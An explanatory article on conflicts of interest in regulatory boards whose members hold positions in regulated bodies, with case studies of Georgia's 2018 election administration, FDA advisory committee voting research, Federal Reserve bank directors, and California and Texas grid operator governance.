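# Conflicts of interest in regulators whose members hold positions in a body they regulate

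## How a regulator's member comes to hold a position in a body it regulates

A regulator makes and enforces rules for an industry or activity, such as banking, electricity supply or elections. Many regulators decide by the vote of a board, and some board members also work for, direct, hold office in, own part of or belong to an organisation that the board oversees. These members have a dual position. Dual positions are common, and legislatures often create them deliberately. Governments that want to regulate the companies training the most capable AI models must also choose whether to create them, since much of the knowledge about those models is inside the companies.

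Dual positions can lead to self-dealing, in which a member uses a regulatory vote or inside information to benefit the other body. They can also lead to deadlock, in which the board lacks the votes or the quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part) to make a valid decision. Deadlock can occur when members recuse themselves, meaning they withdraw because of a conflict of interest, or when opposing blocs cancel each other out. Measures against either problem tend to make the other more likely.

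### The forms a dual position takes

Reserved seats are the easiest form to count because they are written into statute. In *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth (2017) surveyed the laws behind all 1,790 state boards that license occupations in the United States. For 1,515 of them (85 percent), the law requires a majority of members to be active practitioners licensed by that same board. Some of these majorities combine several trades, such as veterinarians and veterinary technicians. A single trade has the majority on 1,239 boards (69 percent). US law also reserves seats for the banks' representatives on the boards of the regional Federal Reserve Banks. A board whose seats are reserved for representatives of the affected interests is called a stakeholder board.

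Industry sometimes chooses the members as well. Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes many licensing rules, reports in *Choosing The Gatekeepers* (2022) that some states require the governor to pick board members from a list supplied by the professional association. The list may have only three or four names. In some cases the association holds an election among licence holders, and the governor must appoint the winners.

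A member can have an outside job or directorship without holding a reserved seat. For example, a governor may appoint an engineer for her knowledge of power grids while she sits on the board of a power company. She then owes loyalty to both the company and the public. A shareholder owes the company no such duty, but the regulator's decisions can change the value of her shares. Party or elected office matters most in election administration, where the regulated bodies are parties and campaigns. A member may also sit on both a parent body and its subsidiary. She then reviews the conduct of a subsidiary she helps run, and may be judging a decision she voted for.

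These forms differ in how easily the member can end the conflict. She can sell shares or resign a directorship and remain a member, but a practitioner in a reserved seat cannot give up her practice without losing the seat. If the law reserves a seat for a practising acupuncturist, for example, an acupuncturist who stopped practising to become impartial would no longer be eligible for it.

The revolving door differs from holding two positions at once because the official moves from the regulator to a firm, or from a firm to the regulator, and holds only one position at the time of the vote. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period between the jobs, but many regulators lack one. Commbox's *Being an Independent Regulator*, which summarises a 2016 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that over half the regulators surveyed placed no restrictions on what their professional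 staff did before or after working there. Regulatory capture is a broader problem, in which a regulator habitually serves the industry instead of the public. Lobbying or dependence on the industry's data can cause it even when no board member holds two positions, and a board with a few industry members may not be captured if the other members outvote them.

### Why legislatures reserve seats for industry

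The usual argument for appointing such members is expertise. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the trade-off in a compilation of federal boards and commissions. A body made up only of members of Congress may stay under congressional control but add little new expertise. A body of private citizens or executive appointees can bring broader expertise but is outside that control. Mixed membership provides some control and some outside expertise. The bodies in this compilation are mainly advisory, however, and a conflicted adviser can do less harm than a conflicted rule-maker. Allensworth found that 78 percent of licensing boards, by contrast, have explicit statutory authority to write rules.

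Self-regulation also appeals to legislatures because people resist rules less when their own colleagues wrote them. Vanderbilt Law School, in an account of Allensworth's later book *The Licensing Racket*, describes a "grand bargain" in which certain professions avoid government interference and enjoy public trust, and in exchange regulate themselves in the interest of public safety. Practitioners also know which shortcuts their colleagues take and what a new rule would cost, while a board of outsiders has to ask the firms, which have reasons to give slanted answers.

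But an industry member can use the same knowledge that makes her useful to work out which rules would keep competitors out, and her seat gives her a vote on them. Allensworth describes a suit by Teladoc, a company offering remote medical consultations, against a Texas medical board rule that a doctor and a patient could not establish a professional relationship without meeting in person. A doctor on that board might vote for the rule because she sincerely thinks remote consultations are unsafe, or because she wants to protect the income of doctors who see patients in person. Her vote would look the same either way, so investigating motive requires studies that compare the votes of members with and without a second position.

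Allensworth accepts that self-regulation may bring expertise into decisions, but argues that it leads to a great deal of self-dealing. She cites an estimate that licensing boards cost American consumers $116 billion a year. That figure is based on the extra wages that licensed workers earn, so it measures the cost of licensing as a whole. It does not show how much consumers would save if differently composed boards oversaw the same licences.

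### How a cure for one problem brings on the other

Suppose a board of five oversees a group of firms. Three members work for the firms. The other two are independent, meaning they have no job, office or financial stake in any regulated body. Three members make a quorum, and a majority of those voting decides. One of the independent members proposes that the firms pay for a yearly outside inspection. The three employees vote against the proposal, and it fails 3 to 2.

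Suppose the legislature now requires recusal. The three employees leave the room, and the two remaining members are too few for a quorum. The result then depends on the default outcome, which is what happens in law when the board does not decide. Here the old rules stay in force, so the firms avoid the inspections just as they did when their employees could vote. If the board had instead been deciding whether to approve a newcomer's product, the lack of a quorum would have kept the newcomer out of the market, which might suit the established firms just as well.

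Cutting the quorum to two allows the independents to pass the inspection rule on their own, but it also allows any two employees to hold a valid meeting when the others are away and decide any matter that doesn't require their recusal. Allensworth read minutes from more than eighty licensing boards and found that the empty seats disproportionately belonged to lay members. New Jersey's board of court reporting has six members and, by law, no professional majority, yet two professionals were sometimes the only members present and made the decisions. Her sample covered about 5 percent of boards and only those that post minutes, so it can't establish how often this happens.

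The legislature might instead give two seats to the firms, two to their customers and one to an independent chair. With all five members present, the chair decides any vote that splits the two sides. If the chair is ill, or the governor leaves the seat empty, such a vote ties 2 to 2 and nothing passes. A casting vote, which is an extra vote the presiding member uses to break a tie, would end the stalemate, but the firms would win 3 to 2 if one of their employees were presiding.

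For any board, let *n* be the number of members able to vote and *q* the number of yes votes that the law requires. A bloc of *b* members can pass a measure alone if *b* ≥ *q*, and can block one if *b* ≥ *n* − *q* + 1. On a full board of five with *q* = 3, passing or blocking a measure takes three members. Raising *q* to four stops a bloc of three from passing measures alone, but lets any two members block any measure. If *q* stays at three and two members recuse themselves, *n* falls to three, and each remaining member has a veto.

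Recusal can also give one side control without causing deadlock. By statute, licence holders do not dominate Indiana's eleven-member board for funerals and cemeteries. Members from the cemetery industry may not vote on the licensing of funeral directors, and funeral directors may not vote on cemetery matters. These rules keep each trade from interfering with the other, but Allensworth points out that they leave licensing questions to seven voting members, most of them licensees.

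### Georgia, 2018

Brian Kemp, Georgia's Republican secretary of state, ran for governor in 2018 while his office administered the election. His second position was as a candidate, running a campaign that his own office regulated. He beat the Democrat Stacey Abrams by about 55,000 votes, with 50.2 percent of the total. Georgia required a runoff if no candidate won a majority.

The Georgia Attorney General's *Official Opinion 2005-3* (2005) states that the secretary of state set the form of the ballots, ruled on candidates' nomination petitions, kept the official list of voters, and received and canvassed the returns. A losing candidate close enough to seek a recount had to apply to the secretary, as Fortune (2018) noted. County officials counted the votes and sent the secretary certified results, and Barrow and Brumback (2018), in *Brian Kemp resigns as Georgia secretary of state*, wrote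 that Kemp's practical role in the tally was not immediately clear.

Georgia law had partly addressed the conflict. *§ 21-2-50. Powers and duties; prohibition against serving in fiduciary capacity* (LegalFix, 2018) barred the secretary of state from a fiduciary role in the campaign of any candidate whose election he would certify, but expressly allowed him to run his own campaign. He also chaired the five-member State Election Board, which investigated complaints and could impose fines. Since 1969, the law had barred every board member except the secretary from running for elected office. Without that exemption, an elected secretary could never seek re-election, but it left the board's most powerful member free to run.

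Critics objected first to Kemp's handling of voter registrations. An Associated Press investigation carried by WUGA (2018) reported that his office had 53,000 applications on hold, many of them under an "exact match" policy that could stop an application over a dropped hyphen. Nearly 70 percent of the applicants were Black, in a state whose population was about 32 percent Black. Kemp called the story a "manufactured headline" and said that his office was following a 2017 state law, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Kemp*. GPB reported that his office also said many of the held forms came from a registration group that Abrams had created. Snopes found the figures correct and noted that the people on hold could still vote on election day. After a trial, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia held in *Fair Fight Action, Inc. v. Raffensperger* (2022) that the matching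 policies violated neither the Constitution nor the Voting Rights Act. That ruling leaves open whether a candidate should have been administering them.

Two days before the vote, Kemp's office announced an investigation of the Democratic Party over what he called a failed attempt to hack the voter registration system. State investigators' files, which ProPublica later described, contained no evidence of such an attempt. The suspicious traffic came from security scans by the US Department of Homeland Security, which Kemp's office had agreed to three months earlier. A voter had found a genuine flaw in the state's website, and the party had only passed on his warning. Kemp's spokeswoman continued to insist that there had been a "failed cyber intrusion" and said that the attorney general had found the referral to law enforcement proper. KVIA's *Georgia AG’s office closes probe of alleged attempted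 hack* supports her on the referral. According to the closing report, the evidence properly gave rise to concerns, though none of it supported a prosecution. This episode comes closer to self-dealing than anything else alleged in 2018, because Kemp used the powers of his office against his opponent's party on a charge that proved baseless. The files do not show why his staff blamed the Democrats, and the investigators never interviewed him, so his motive remains unproven.

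The State Election Board came close to the deadlock of the five-member example. On 24 October the Georgia branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, complained to the board that voting machines had switched votes from Abrams to Kemp, which Kemp's office called unsubstantiated. The board's code of conduct told members to stay out of a matter if they had endorsed or given money to the campaign of a respondent, complainant or witness. The complaint named the secretary's office and four counties but not Kemp personally, so the code did not clearly exclude him. According to Atlanta magazine's *The complicated business of running for governor*, a complaint naming Kemp would have required him to withdraw, along with two members who had each given his campaign at least $1,000. A fourth member, who had given $1,000 to Abrams, said he would also recuse himself, though the rule did not strictly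 require it. The magazine assumed that the one remaining member could act for the board, but the Attorney General's 2005 opinion put the quorum at three and found no authority for members to act without it. If that was still the law in 2018, the board could not have decided a complaint that named Kemp.

Kemp was asked in a debate whether he would step down or recuse himself from a recount. He answered that he had taken an oath to serve as secretary and would keep doing so, and that bipartisan county boards would handle any recount, according to Atlanta magazine's *Stacey Abrams and Brian Kemp's first debate*. Among earlier secretaries, Karen Handel resigned when she ran for governor in 2010, while Cathy Cox stayed in office during her run in the 2006 election but appointed a replacement for her work on the election board. Election Law Blog quotes the election law scholar Rick Hasen, who thought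 that any secretary elected on a party ticket has a conflict, and that the problem is "of a different magnitude" when the secretary is on the ballot.

No court ruled on that point. Five voters sued on election day to bar Kemp from any further role in managing his own election, and he resigned as secretary on 8 November as the hearing began. The judge said he would dismiss the case, according to Courthouse News. The legislature has since removed the secretary from the State Election Board, but the secretary remains the state's chief election official. Informing Democracy's *Secretary of State* lists the removal among the reactions to the 2020 election.

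## Evidence that a second position changes decisions

One election is not enough to establish Kemp's motive, but researchers have compared many votes by members with and without an outside tie. Much of this research covers advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where outside experts vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a new drug. These studies are only indirect evidence about regulators with dual positions, because committee members advise the FDA rather than make the final decision, and many of their ties are looser than a job or a directorship.

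### Votes on new drugs

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had no financial ties with those who had ties only to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) and those who had ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. She reported the results as odds ratios, which divide the odds that a member with ties votes for the sponsor by the odds for a member without ties. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

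Members with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of supporting it that members without ties had (p = 0.03). If a member without ties would support the sponsor half the time, a member tied only to the sponsor would do so about 60 percent of the time. For members with ties to both sides, Pham-Kanter found an odds ratio of 1.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48).

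The association varied by type of tie. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had an odds ratio of 4.97 for voting in its favour, which would raise a 50 percent chance of a favourable vote to 83 percent. That estimate is imprecise, since its p-value of 0.005 implies a 95 percent interval of very roughly 1.6 to 15. Members who owned part of the sponsor, or gave paid talks for it alone, also voted in its favour more often, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

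The main weakness of this evidence is that companies choose whom to pay. A company may invite a doctor onto its advisory board because she already thinks highly of its drug, in which case she might have voted the same way without the invitation.

### Would mixed interests cancel out?

In an interview with Relias Media, Pham-Kanter offered two explanations for why members with several ties showed no detectable bias. These members may depend less on any one firm, or they may have had more expertise or scepticism to begin with. Adding a tie to a competitor would make a biased member fairer under the first explanation but not the second. She also warned that some doctors might collect extra ties to disguise a bias.

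The two groups also might not differ. The p-value for members with ties to both sides implies a confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.7, which includes the 1.49 found for members tied only to the sponsor. The data are compatible both with no bias in the mixed group and with as much bias as in the sponsor-only group.

Even if having several ties does make an individual impartial, that would not show that a board with one employee from each of five rival firms is impartial, because each employee has a single tie, the kind associated with biased votes. Such a board can be balanced only if its members' biases oppose one another. They might when the board decides whether to admit one firm's product, although the other four members could then vote to keep a competitor out. When the board decides whether all five firms should pay for yearly inspections, the members have the same interest, so drawing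 them from rival firms does not balance the board.

An earlier study, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), published in the Journal of the American Medical Association, casts doubt on the idea that rivals' interests reliably oppose each other. It covered FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that members with ties to a competitor were 20 percent more likely than others at the same meeting to vote for the drug under review. It found no significant effect of ties to the sponsor. People who work with drug companies may be more willing to approve drugs, whoever makes them. But the researchers had to exclude meetings with no relevant conflict and unanimous meetings, where members' votes didn't differ. That left only 18 meetings for competitor ties and 11 for sponsor ties. Pham-Kanter, using a larger sample, detected no bias among members with ties to competitors.

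### From biased votes to different outcomes

A biased vote changes a committee's decision only if the margin is small. The 2006 study tested this by recounting the votes without the conflicted members. The recount was less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8, and equally favourable at 4, but the majority did not switch sides at any of them.

The outcome was different at a 2005 meeting, just after the study period, when the committee considered three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. According to *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market if the conflicted members had been excluded.

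Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, are more sceptical that money drives the votes. Using the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, they found a consistent but weak link with votes for approval. Using a broader definition, the link was significant and negative. Members' expertise and other characteristics explained the votes better. After an act of Congress effectively excluded conflicted members, average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose, the opposite of what one would expect if the excluded members had been pushing drugs through. The drugs under review may also have changed, but the comparison suggests that the people who replace conflicted experts can differ from them in more than their finances.

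The same two researchers had earlier compared committee votes with what investors expected. According to Gaffney (2015), *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, conflicted committees accounted for 42 percent of the approval votes that surprised the stock market, although they made up most of the sample. Committees with and without conflicts recommended approval at almost the same rate, 70.0 and 69.1 percent. The comparison with investors' expectations could miss bias, because a biased vote would not surprise investors who knew about a committee's ties and already expected it to favor approval. Gaffney adds that the researchers did not match committee votes to FDA decisions drug by drug, or check which drugs later had safety problems.

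In a recent review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand judged the evidence on committee members' votes mixed. The results were much more consistent for members of the public who testify at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. However, speakers do not vote, and companies have good reason to fund people who already support their products.

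### Vaccine advisers

The most prominent recent dispute is about how many advisers have conflicts at all. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, claimed that 97 percent of members had conflicts on the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. In June 2025 he dismissed every member (KFF, *Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, 2025).

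In *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (2025), Kanter (the Pham-Kanter of the 2014 study), Mankowitz and Lurie traced his figure to a 2000 congressional report on a single vaccine. They counted reported conflicts at 99 voting meetings of the CDC committee and 86 of the FDA's vaccine committee. The share of CDC committee members reporting a conflict fell from 42.8 percent in 2000 to 5.0 percent in 2024. On the FDA committee, it has been below 4 percent since 2010. Most of the conflicts involved research funding. Since 2016, less than 1 percent of members on either committee have had conflicts from consulting fees, shares or royalties.

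These figures do not show whether conflicts changed any votes. The CDC committee expects members to recuse themselves from votes on a product in which they have a current conflict, so there should be few conflicted votes to study. The counts also depend on what members disclose. At the FDA, officials check for conflicts using a form that members fill out themselves, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office.

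### Bankers on Federal Reserve Bank boards

The banking studies cover people who actually hold two positions. Local banks elect three bankers to the board of each regional Federal Reserve Bank, and these bankers usually keep their jobs while they serve. The studies had no individual votes to compare, so they tested whether the directors' employers benefited.

Adams (2017), in *Good News for Some Banks*, measured the abnormal return on a company's shares when one of its executives won a board seat between 1990 and 2009. An abnormal return is the part of a price change that movements in the wider market do not explain. It averaged 0.99 percent for bankers' employers and −0.57 percent for the employers of non-bankers who joined the same boards. The gap suggests that investors thought a seat had a value specific to banks. Adams found that measures of corporate reputation explained little of the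 effect, which suggests that this value was not mainly prestige. However, share prices reflect only what investors believed, and they are available only for companies with traded shares.

Adams found signs that part of the value was information. Minutes from the New York Fed show that banker directors were particularly likely to attend when staff reported on the financial sector or the economic outlook. She also compared purchases that the same person made of the same employer's shares at different times. The market's reaction to a banker's purchase was 1.3 percent higher when the banker was serving on a Reserve Bank board than at other times. Other directors' purchases showed no such difference. Investors apparently thought that serving bankers knew more, which is consistent with self-dealing through inside information but doesn't prove that any director traded on it.

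Adams's evidence on lenient supervision is less clear. Banks were less likely to receive a severe enforcement action from the Federal Reserve while one of their executives held a seat. When Adams used contested elections to adjust for how banks obtain seats, she found that banks with a seat received more enforcement actions, but mainly milder ones. She suggests that these banks may take more risks because they expect lenient treatment, and calls for further research.

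Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2019), in *Is the Fox Guarding the Henhouse?*, studied that risk-taking at 411 US banks from 2002 to 2013. Their starting point is that a bank with riskier assets should borrow less, so that its shareholders can absorb the losses. They tested whether this discipline weakened when a bank gained a board member with experience as a Reserve Bank director or Federal Reserve adviser. In simplified form, their equation is:

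*B*/*V* = *α*₀ + *α*₁*σ* + *α*₂(*G* × *σ*) + *α*₃*G* + controls

Here *B* is the bank's debt, *V* is the market value of its assets and *σ* is how much that value fluctuates. *G* is 1 if the bank gained a connected board member that year and 0 otherwise. A negative *α*₁ means riskier banks borrow less, and a positive *α*₂ means a new connection weakens this relationship. In one of the strictest versions, *α*₁ was −9.4 and *α*₂ was 0.57, so the relationship weakened by about 6 percent. When a bank lost a connection, the relationship strengthened by about 8 percent.

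The second test concerned who bears a bank's risk. If an insured bank fails, the deposit insurer covers the losses that the bank's assets cannot, but if its risks succeed, shareholders keep the profits. The insurance is therefore worth more to shareholders when the bank takes more risk. Lim and colleagues estimated that gaining a connection increased this benefit from extra risk by about 17 percent. They used a financial model because the benefit can't be observed directly.

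The study's main measure counts both past and current service, on advisory councils as well as boards, so it doesn't isolate the effect of holding two positions at once. The study reports broadly similar results when it counts only current roles. Reserve Bank directors have no say in the supervision of individual banks, so if the connection does cause the leniency, it probably works through personal relationships with officials and not through directors' votes.

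### The selection problem

Adams found that large banks were more likely to win these seats. Supervisors might treat a large bank gently whether or not it has a seat, because its failure would do so much damage. If they do, an effect of size would look like an effect of the seat in a simple comparison of banks with and without one. Better-run firms may also be more likely to win seats, and their later success would look like a benefit of the position.

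Lim and colleagues dealt with part of this by comparing banks of similar size, and by comparing the same bank before and after its connections changed. That removes differences that stay constant over time, but it doesn't help if a bank recruits a well-connected board member while planning riskier lending. So they also examined planned retirements of Reserve Bank presidents, which weaken a bank's relationship with the outgoing president at a time the bank did not choose. They say they still cannot conclusively show that the connections caused the risk-taking.

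In the drug studies, the equivalent problem is that companies often want to hire the leading experts on a disease. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, collected data on FDA advisers' degrees, fields and scientific work, and built a statistical model that estimates each adviser's skill separately from any bias that comes with financial ties. The estimates still depend on how well the model describes how experts vote.

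The evidence would be more convincing if a regulator drew industry members at random from a list of qualified candidates. The firms that won and lost the draw would then differ only by chance, so any later difference in their treatment could be attributed to the seat. Close elections approximate a random draw, since a candidate who wins by one vote probably resembles one who loses by one. But fewer than a third of the elections for banker seats in Adams's data had more than one candidate, and local banking associations may settle many of the nominations beforehand. Researchers could also use term limits, which force a director out on a date fixed years earlier, to check whether the regulator treats the director's employer differently after the director leaves.

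### Which ties the evidence covers

The best evidence on votes concerns people who stand to gain from a single company because they advise it or own part of it. Pham-Kanter's data show a strong link between these ties and votes, but no one has ruled out that companies pick people who already agree with them. Research funding looks less worrying when it comes from several competitors. In a talk reported in AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*, Kanter said that members who did research for multiple competitors voted no differently from members without ties. There is reasonable evidence that banks benefit when their executives sit on Reserve Bank boards, but none that the executives' votes cause the benefit.

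Indirect ties have received less attention. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) measured how often drug companies fund the advocacy groups of members who represent patients and consumers, but did not test whether these ties affect votes.

None of these studies measures the effect of party office, of a candidacy like Kemp's, or of sitting on the boards of both a parent body and its subsidiary. None compares how employees of regulated firms and independent members vote on binding rules. Allensworth's survey shows how many licensing boards give practitioners a majority, but not how those practitioners would have voted without a licence to protect. The effect on employees could be larger than on FDA advisers, since a salary usually matters more than a consulting fee and the employees' vote is final. It could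 also be smaller if employees whose conflict is obvious take more care to appear fair.

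## Excluding people with a stake from the board

An exclusion rule bars people with specified ties to regulated bodies from joining the regulator's board. A legislature may prefer such a rule when it cannot tell how much a job in the industry would sway a member's vote. Because members then have few conflicts that require recusal, the rule can limit self-dealing without leaving the board short of a quorum. Critics object that the board loses people who understand the industry, and that whoever appoints the replacements gains control. California and Texas both replaced stakeholder boards for their electricity grids with boards of outsiders, and their experience is relevant to both objections.

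### What the rule has to settle

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between US states, wrote a fairly complete exclusion rule in its *Order Concerning Governance of the California Independent System Operator Corporation* (2002). The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) is a nonprofit company that runs most of the state's grid and a wholesale power market. A court struck down the order before the rule took effect, but the rule's terms show the choices involved in excluding people with a stake.

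Whoever drafts the rule first has to decide which ties disqualify a director. FERC barred the operator's directors from being officers, directors, partners or employees of a market participant, roughly a firm with a commercial interest in the operator's decisions. It also barred any "material ongoing business or professional relationship" with one. The second test covers consultants and outside lawyers, but someone has to judge which relationships are material.

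FERC's rule barred directors, their spouses and their minor children from owning securities in a market participant. A new director had six months to sell, so during that time she could have voted on matters that affected her own shares. The ban did not mention adult children, parents or siblings.

A rule also needs a look-back period, or an executive could resign and start regulating her old employer days later. FERC chose two years, but its conflict rules did not limit the jobs a director could take after leaving the board. A longer period excludes more people who are still loyal to a former employer, but it also excludes more people with current knowledge.

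FERC assigned the first screening of candidates for compliance to an executive search firm, which could not have an ongoing business relationship with market participants in California. A selection committee could later remove a director for cause. Neither safeguard would have helped much against a director who concealed a shareholding, and the self-reported forms used at the FDA have the same weakness.

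The last choice is who appoints the board. Under FERC's plan, the industry would have lost its seats on the board but kept a large part in filling them. The selection committee would have had 36 members, six from each of six classes of stakeholder, such as generators, owners of transmission lines and public interest groups. Each member could cast as many votes as there were open seats, with no more than one for any candidate on the search firm's list. No class could fill the board alone, but any 19 members who agreed on a slate could have elected the whole board.

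### California's 26-member board

Independent grid operators were themselves a response to a conflict of interest. The D.C. Circuit's *California Independent System Operator Corporation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2004) describes how utilities that owned both power plants and transmission lines could use the lines to favour their own plants over competitors'. In 1996 FERC required utilities to open their lines to rivals on equal terms and encouraged them to hand control of the lines to independent operators. California created its operator the same year. State law reserved board seats for eleven classes of stakeholder and required every member to live in California. FERC generally approved this structure but rejected the residence requirement as unduly discriminatory.

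The stakeholder board seems to have worked while the market was calm. Consultants who later audited the operator for FERC called the board "very effective until the crisis hit in mid-2000", when wholesale prices in California soared. By November 2000, FERC had concluded that the 26 members struggled so much to decide divisive questions that the board had become ineffective. It also found that members were under "undue pressure from various sources" and that the board was not functioning independently.

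California's board therefore had both of the problems that dual positions can cause. During a price crisis, many decisions move money between buyers and sellers, and both groups had seats. The board's size may also have mattered, since 26 people would find it hard to settle complex questions quickly even if none of them worked for a power company. FERC's account doesn't include the number of failed votes, which would help separate the effect of the board's size from that of its members' conflicting interests.

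FERC proposed a board of nine members with no stake in the market. In December 2000 it adopted the principle of a non-stakeholder board and allowed until April 2001 for talks with the state on how to select the board.

### A governor's board and a state that bought power

On 18 January 2001, without waiting for the talks, California's governor signed a law that replaced the 26 members with five of his own appointees, subject to confirmation by the Electricity Oversight Board, a state agency. The attorney general sued on 23 January to force the old members out, and they resigned two days later.

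The new law barred anyone affiliated with "any actual or potential participant" in the operator's markets from the board. None of the governor's appointees worked for a power company. They were a cabinet secretary, one of his senior advisers, a lawyer from a consumer group, the president of a Silicon Valley manufacturers' association, and a lawyer who had once chaired the Oversight Board.

But on the day the governor signed the law, the state's Department of Water Resources began buying electricity under emergency powers, and became the largest buyer in California's wholesale market. The department reported to the governor, who also chose the people running the market. A buyer gains from low prices, and two of the five board members were state employees. Power companies argued that the board now broke even California's own exclusion rule. The operator replied in a footnote to a filing that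 the state was not a market participant.

Evidence of favouritism came mainly from the audit. The operator's officers told the consultants about pressure to give the department's staff access to the operating floor and to key market information. Such access could let a buyer use inside information against the sellers, which would be self-dealing by the state. The consultants also reported that almost everyone in the industry thought the operator had lost its independence. FERC cited a government report saying that companies considering new power plants in California feared the department was receiving favourable treatment.

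The board's defenders pointed out that its members owed a legal duty to the operator alone, disclosed their investments, met in public and could be fined for misconduct. The Oversight Board thought the complaints were more about perception than reality, and reflected the power companies' wish to remove the state from the board. These companies did stand to gain from a weaker buyer. FERC answered that even the perception of bias could deter investment in new plants. FERC did not identify a transaction in which the board had favoured the department, so the case for self-dealing was weaker than the case that sellers no longer trusted the operator.

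In July 2002 FERC ordered California to replace the five members by the start of 2003, using its own exclusion rule and selection committee.

### The court ruling and the compromise

The operator and two state agencies challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. FERC relied on a section of the Federal Power Act that lets it correct any unjust "rule, regulation, practice, or contract" affecting an electricity rate. It argued that the way a utility chooses its board is a practice that affects rates.

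In June 2004 the D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected this argument. Because the words around "practice" concern rates and charges, the judges limited the term to conduct that directly affects rates or is closely related to them. Another section of the Act gives FERC a narrow power over conflicts of interest among utility directors, and Congress would have had no reason to write it if FERC could already redesign any board. The court added that FERC's reading would also let it replace the directors of a private company such as Duke Energy.

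The court left FERC an indirect remedy, which was to refuse, or threaten to refuse, to recognise the California ISO as an independent operator. FERC's lawyer had told the judges that the commission considered this too drastic. This difficulty is common when one authority sets the standard for independence and another appoints the board, because the only sanction available may disrupt the whole system.

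The two sides reached a compromise the next year, which FERC accepted in its *Order on Petition for Declaratory Order and Remand* (2005). A search firm would find at least four candidates for each vacancy, and a committee of 36 stakeholders would rank them. The governor could ignore the rankings and appoint someone else, subject to confirmation by the state Senate. The new exclusion rule was stricter than FERC's in one respect, because candidates on the search firm's list could not work for, advise or have any financial interest in an electricity business anywhere in the United States.

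FERC also declared the existing board independent, although the governor had chosen its members without this process. The two members who worked for groups representing electricity users had left. More importantly, state law had ended the department's authority to buy power for the utilities at the end of 2002. The state therefore had much less to gain from the governor's power of appointment, which had barely changed. It still held long-term power contracts, and its water project accounted for about 5 percent of demand on the operator's grid. FERC nevertheless found no evidence that the current board had favoured any branch of the state government.

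### California's governance in 2026

The governor still appoints the five members to three-year terms, and the Senate confirms them, according to a California Senate analysis. The objection to a state-controlled board has returned because the operator now runs markets for utilities in other states. California Political Review's *California's electricity market's big week* (2026) reports that the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydropower in the Northwest, announced in 2025 that it intended to join a competing market. Many in the region feared that a California-run market would favour California.

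This time the legislature agreed to give up some control. A 2025 law, Assembly Bill 825, allows the operator to pass authority over the regional markets to a new nonprofit called the Regional Organization for Western Energy (ROWE). A search firm helped a nominating committee choose candidates for the first board, and ROWE's temporary Formation Board was to appoint the directors, according to the West-Wide Governance Pathways Initiative's *Formation committee update* (2026). The five directors, none of them appointed by the governor of California, took their seats in the autumn.

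Schultz explains in *Pathways implementation team updates and next steps* that the transfer cannot happen before 1 January 2028, and that the California ISO's board must first find that ROWE meets the law's tests of independence. California's utilities commission must make the same finding before the utilities it regulates may take part. Both findings leave California officials to judge whether the new body is independent enough of California. The California ISO's *Decision on Regional Organization for Western Energy loan guarantee for start-up funding* (2026) records that the ISO's board also voted 5 to 0 to guarantee up to $8.5 million of ROWE's start-up borrowing, provided that FERC accepted a way to recover the cost.

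On 1 December 2026, ROWE and the California ISO announced a framework that would give ROWE the final say on regional market rules before they go to FERC. The ISO would still run the markets, and its governor-appointed board would keep control of the grid, according to its *ROWE and CAISO announce conceptual framework for independent regional market governance*. ROWE would therefore rely on the staff and systems of an organisation whose board is still chosen by one state. The law gives utilities some protection against this because, according to a California Assembly analysis, it requires that any participant be able to withdraw with reasonable notice and without penalties. Bonneville's new administrator has promised to reconsider its choice of market "with fresh eyes".

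### Texas after the 2021 blackouts

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of Texas. Before 2021, its 16-seat board had five directors without industry ties. The other seats were held by representatives of power companies and consumers, ERCOT's chief executive, and the chair of the state's Public Utility Commission. In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment, and millions of Texans lost electricity. Public anger turned to the board, particularly its members who lived outside Texas. Several members resigned within days, including four of the five directors without industry ties.

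The legislature rebuilt the board in Senate Bill 2 that June. Eight directors with no ties to market participants now hold most of the votes. They must live in Texas and have executive experience in a field such as finance, engineering or electricity market design. A committee selects them with the help of an outside consulting firm, and the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the state House each appoint one of its three members. The head of the state office that represents consumers also votes, while the chief executive and the utility commission's representatives attend without a vote. The legislature added a second seat for the commission in 2023, and the arrangement otherwise remains in force.

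Power companies still influence ERCOT's rules through its advisory committees, where each industry sector has a share of the vote. The committees recommend rule changes, which need approval from the board and then the utility commission. Texas thus removed the industry's votes on the board but kept a formal way for it to contribute its knowledge.

The Texas reform is weak evidence that stakeholder directors had caused the blackouts. Frozen equipment and gas shortages account for most of the lost power, and ERCOT had no authority to force generators to prepare for the cold. The legislature made other changes at the same time, including to weatherproofing requirements and the commission's oversight of ERCOT, so any later improvement in reliability could come from those changes instead of the new board.

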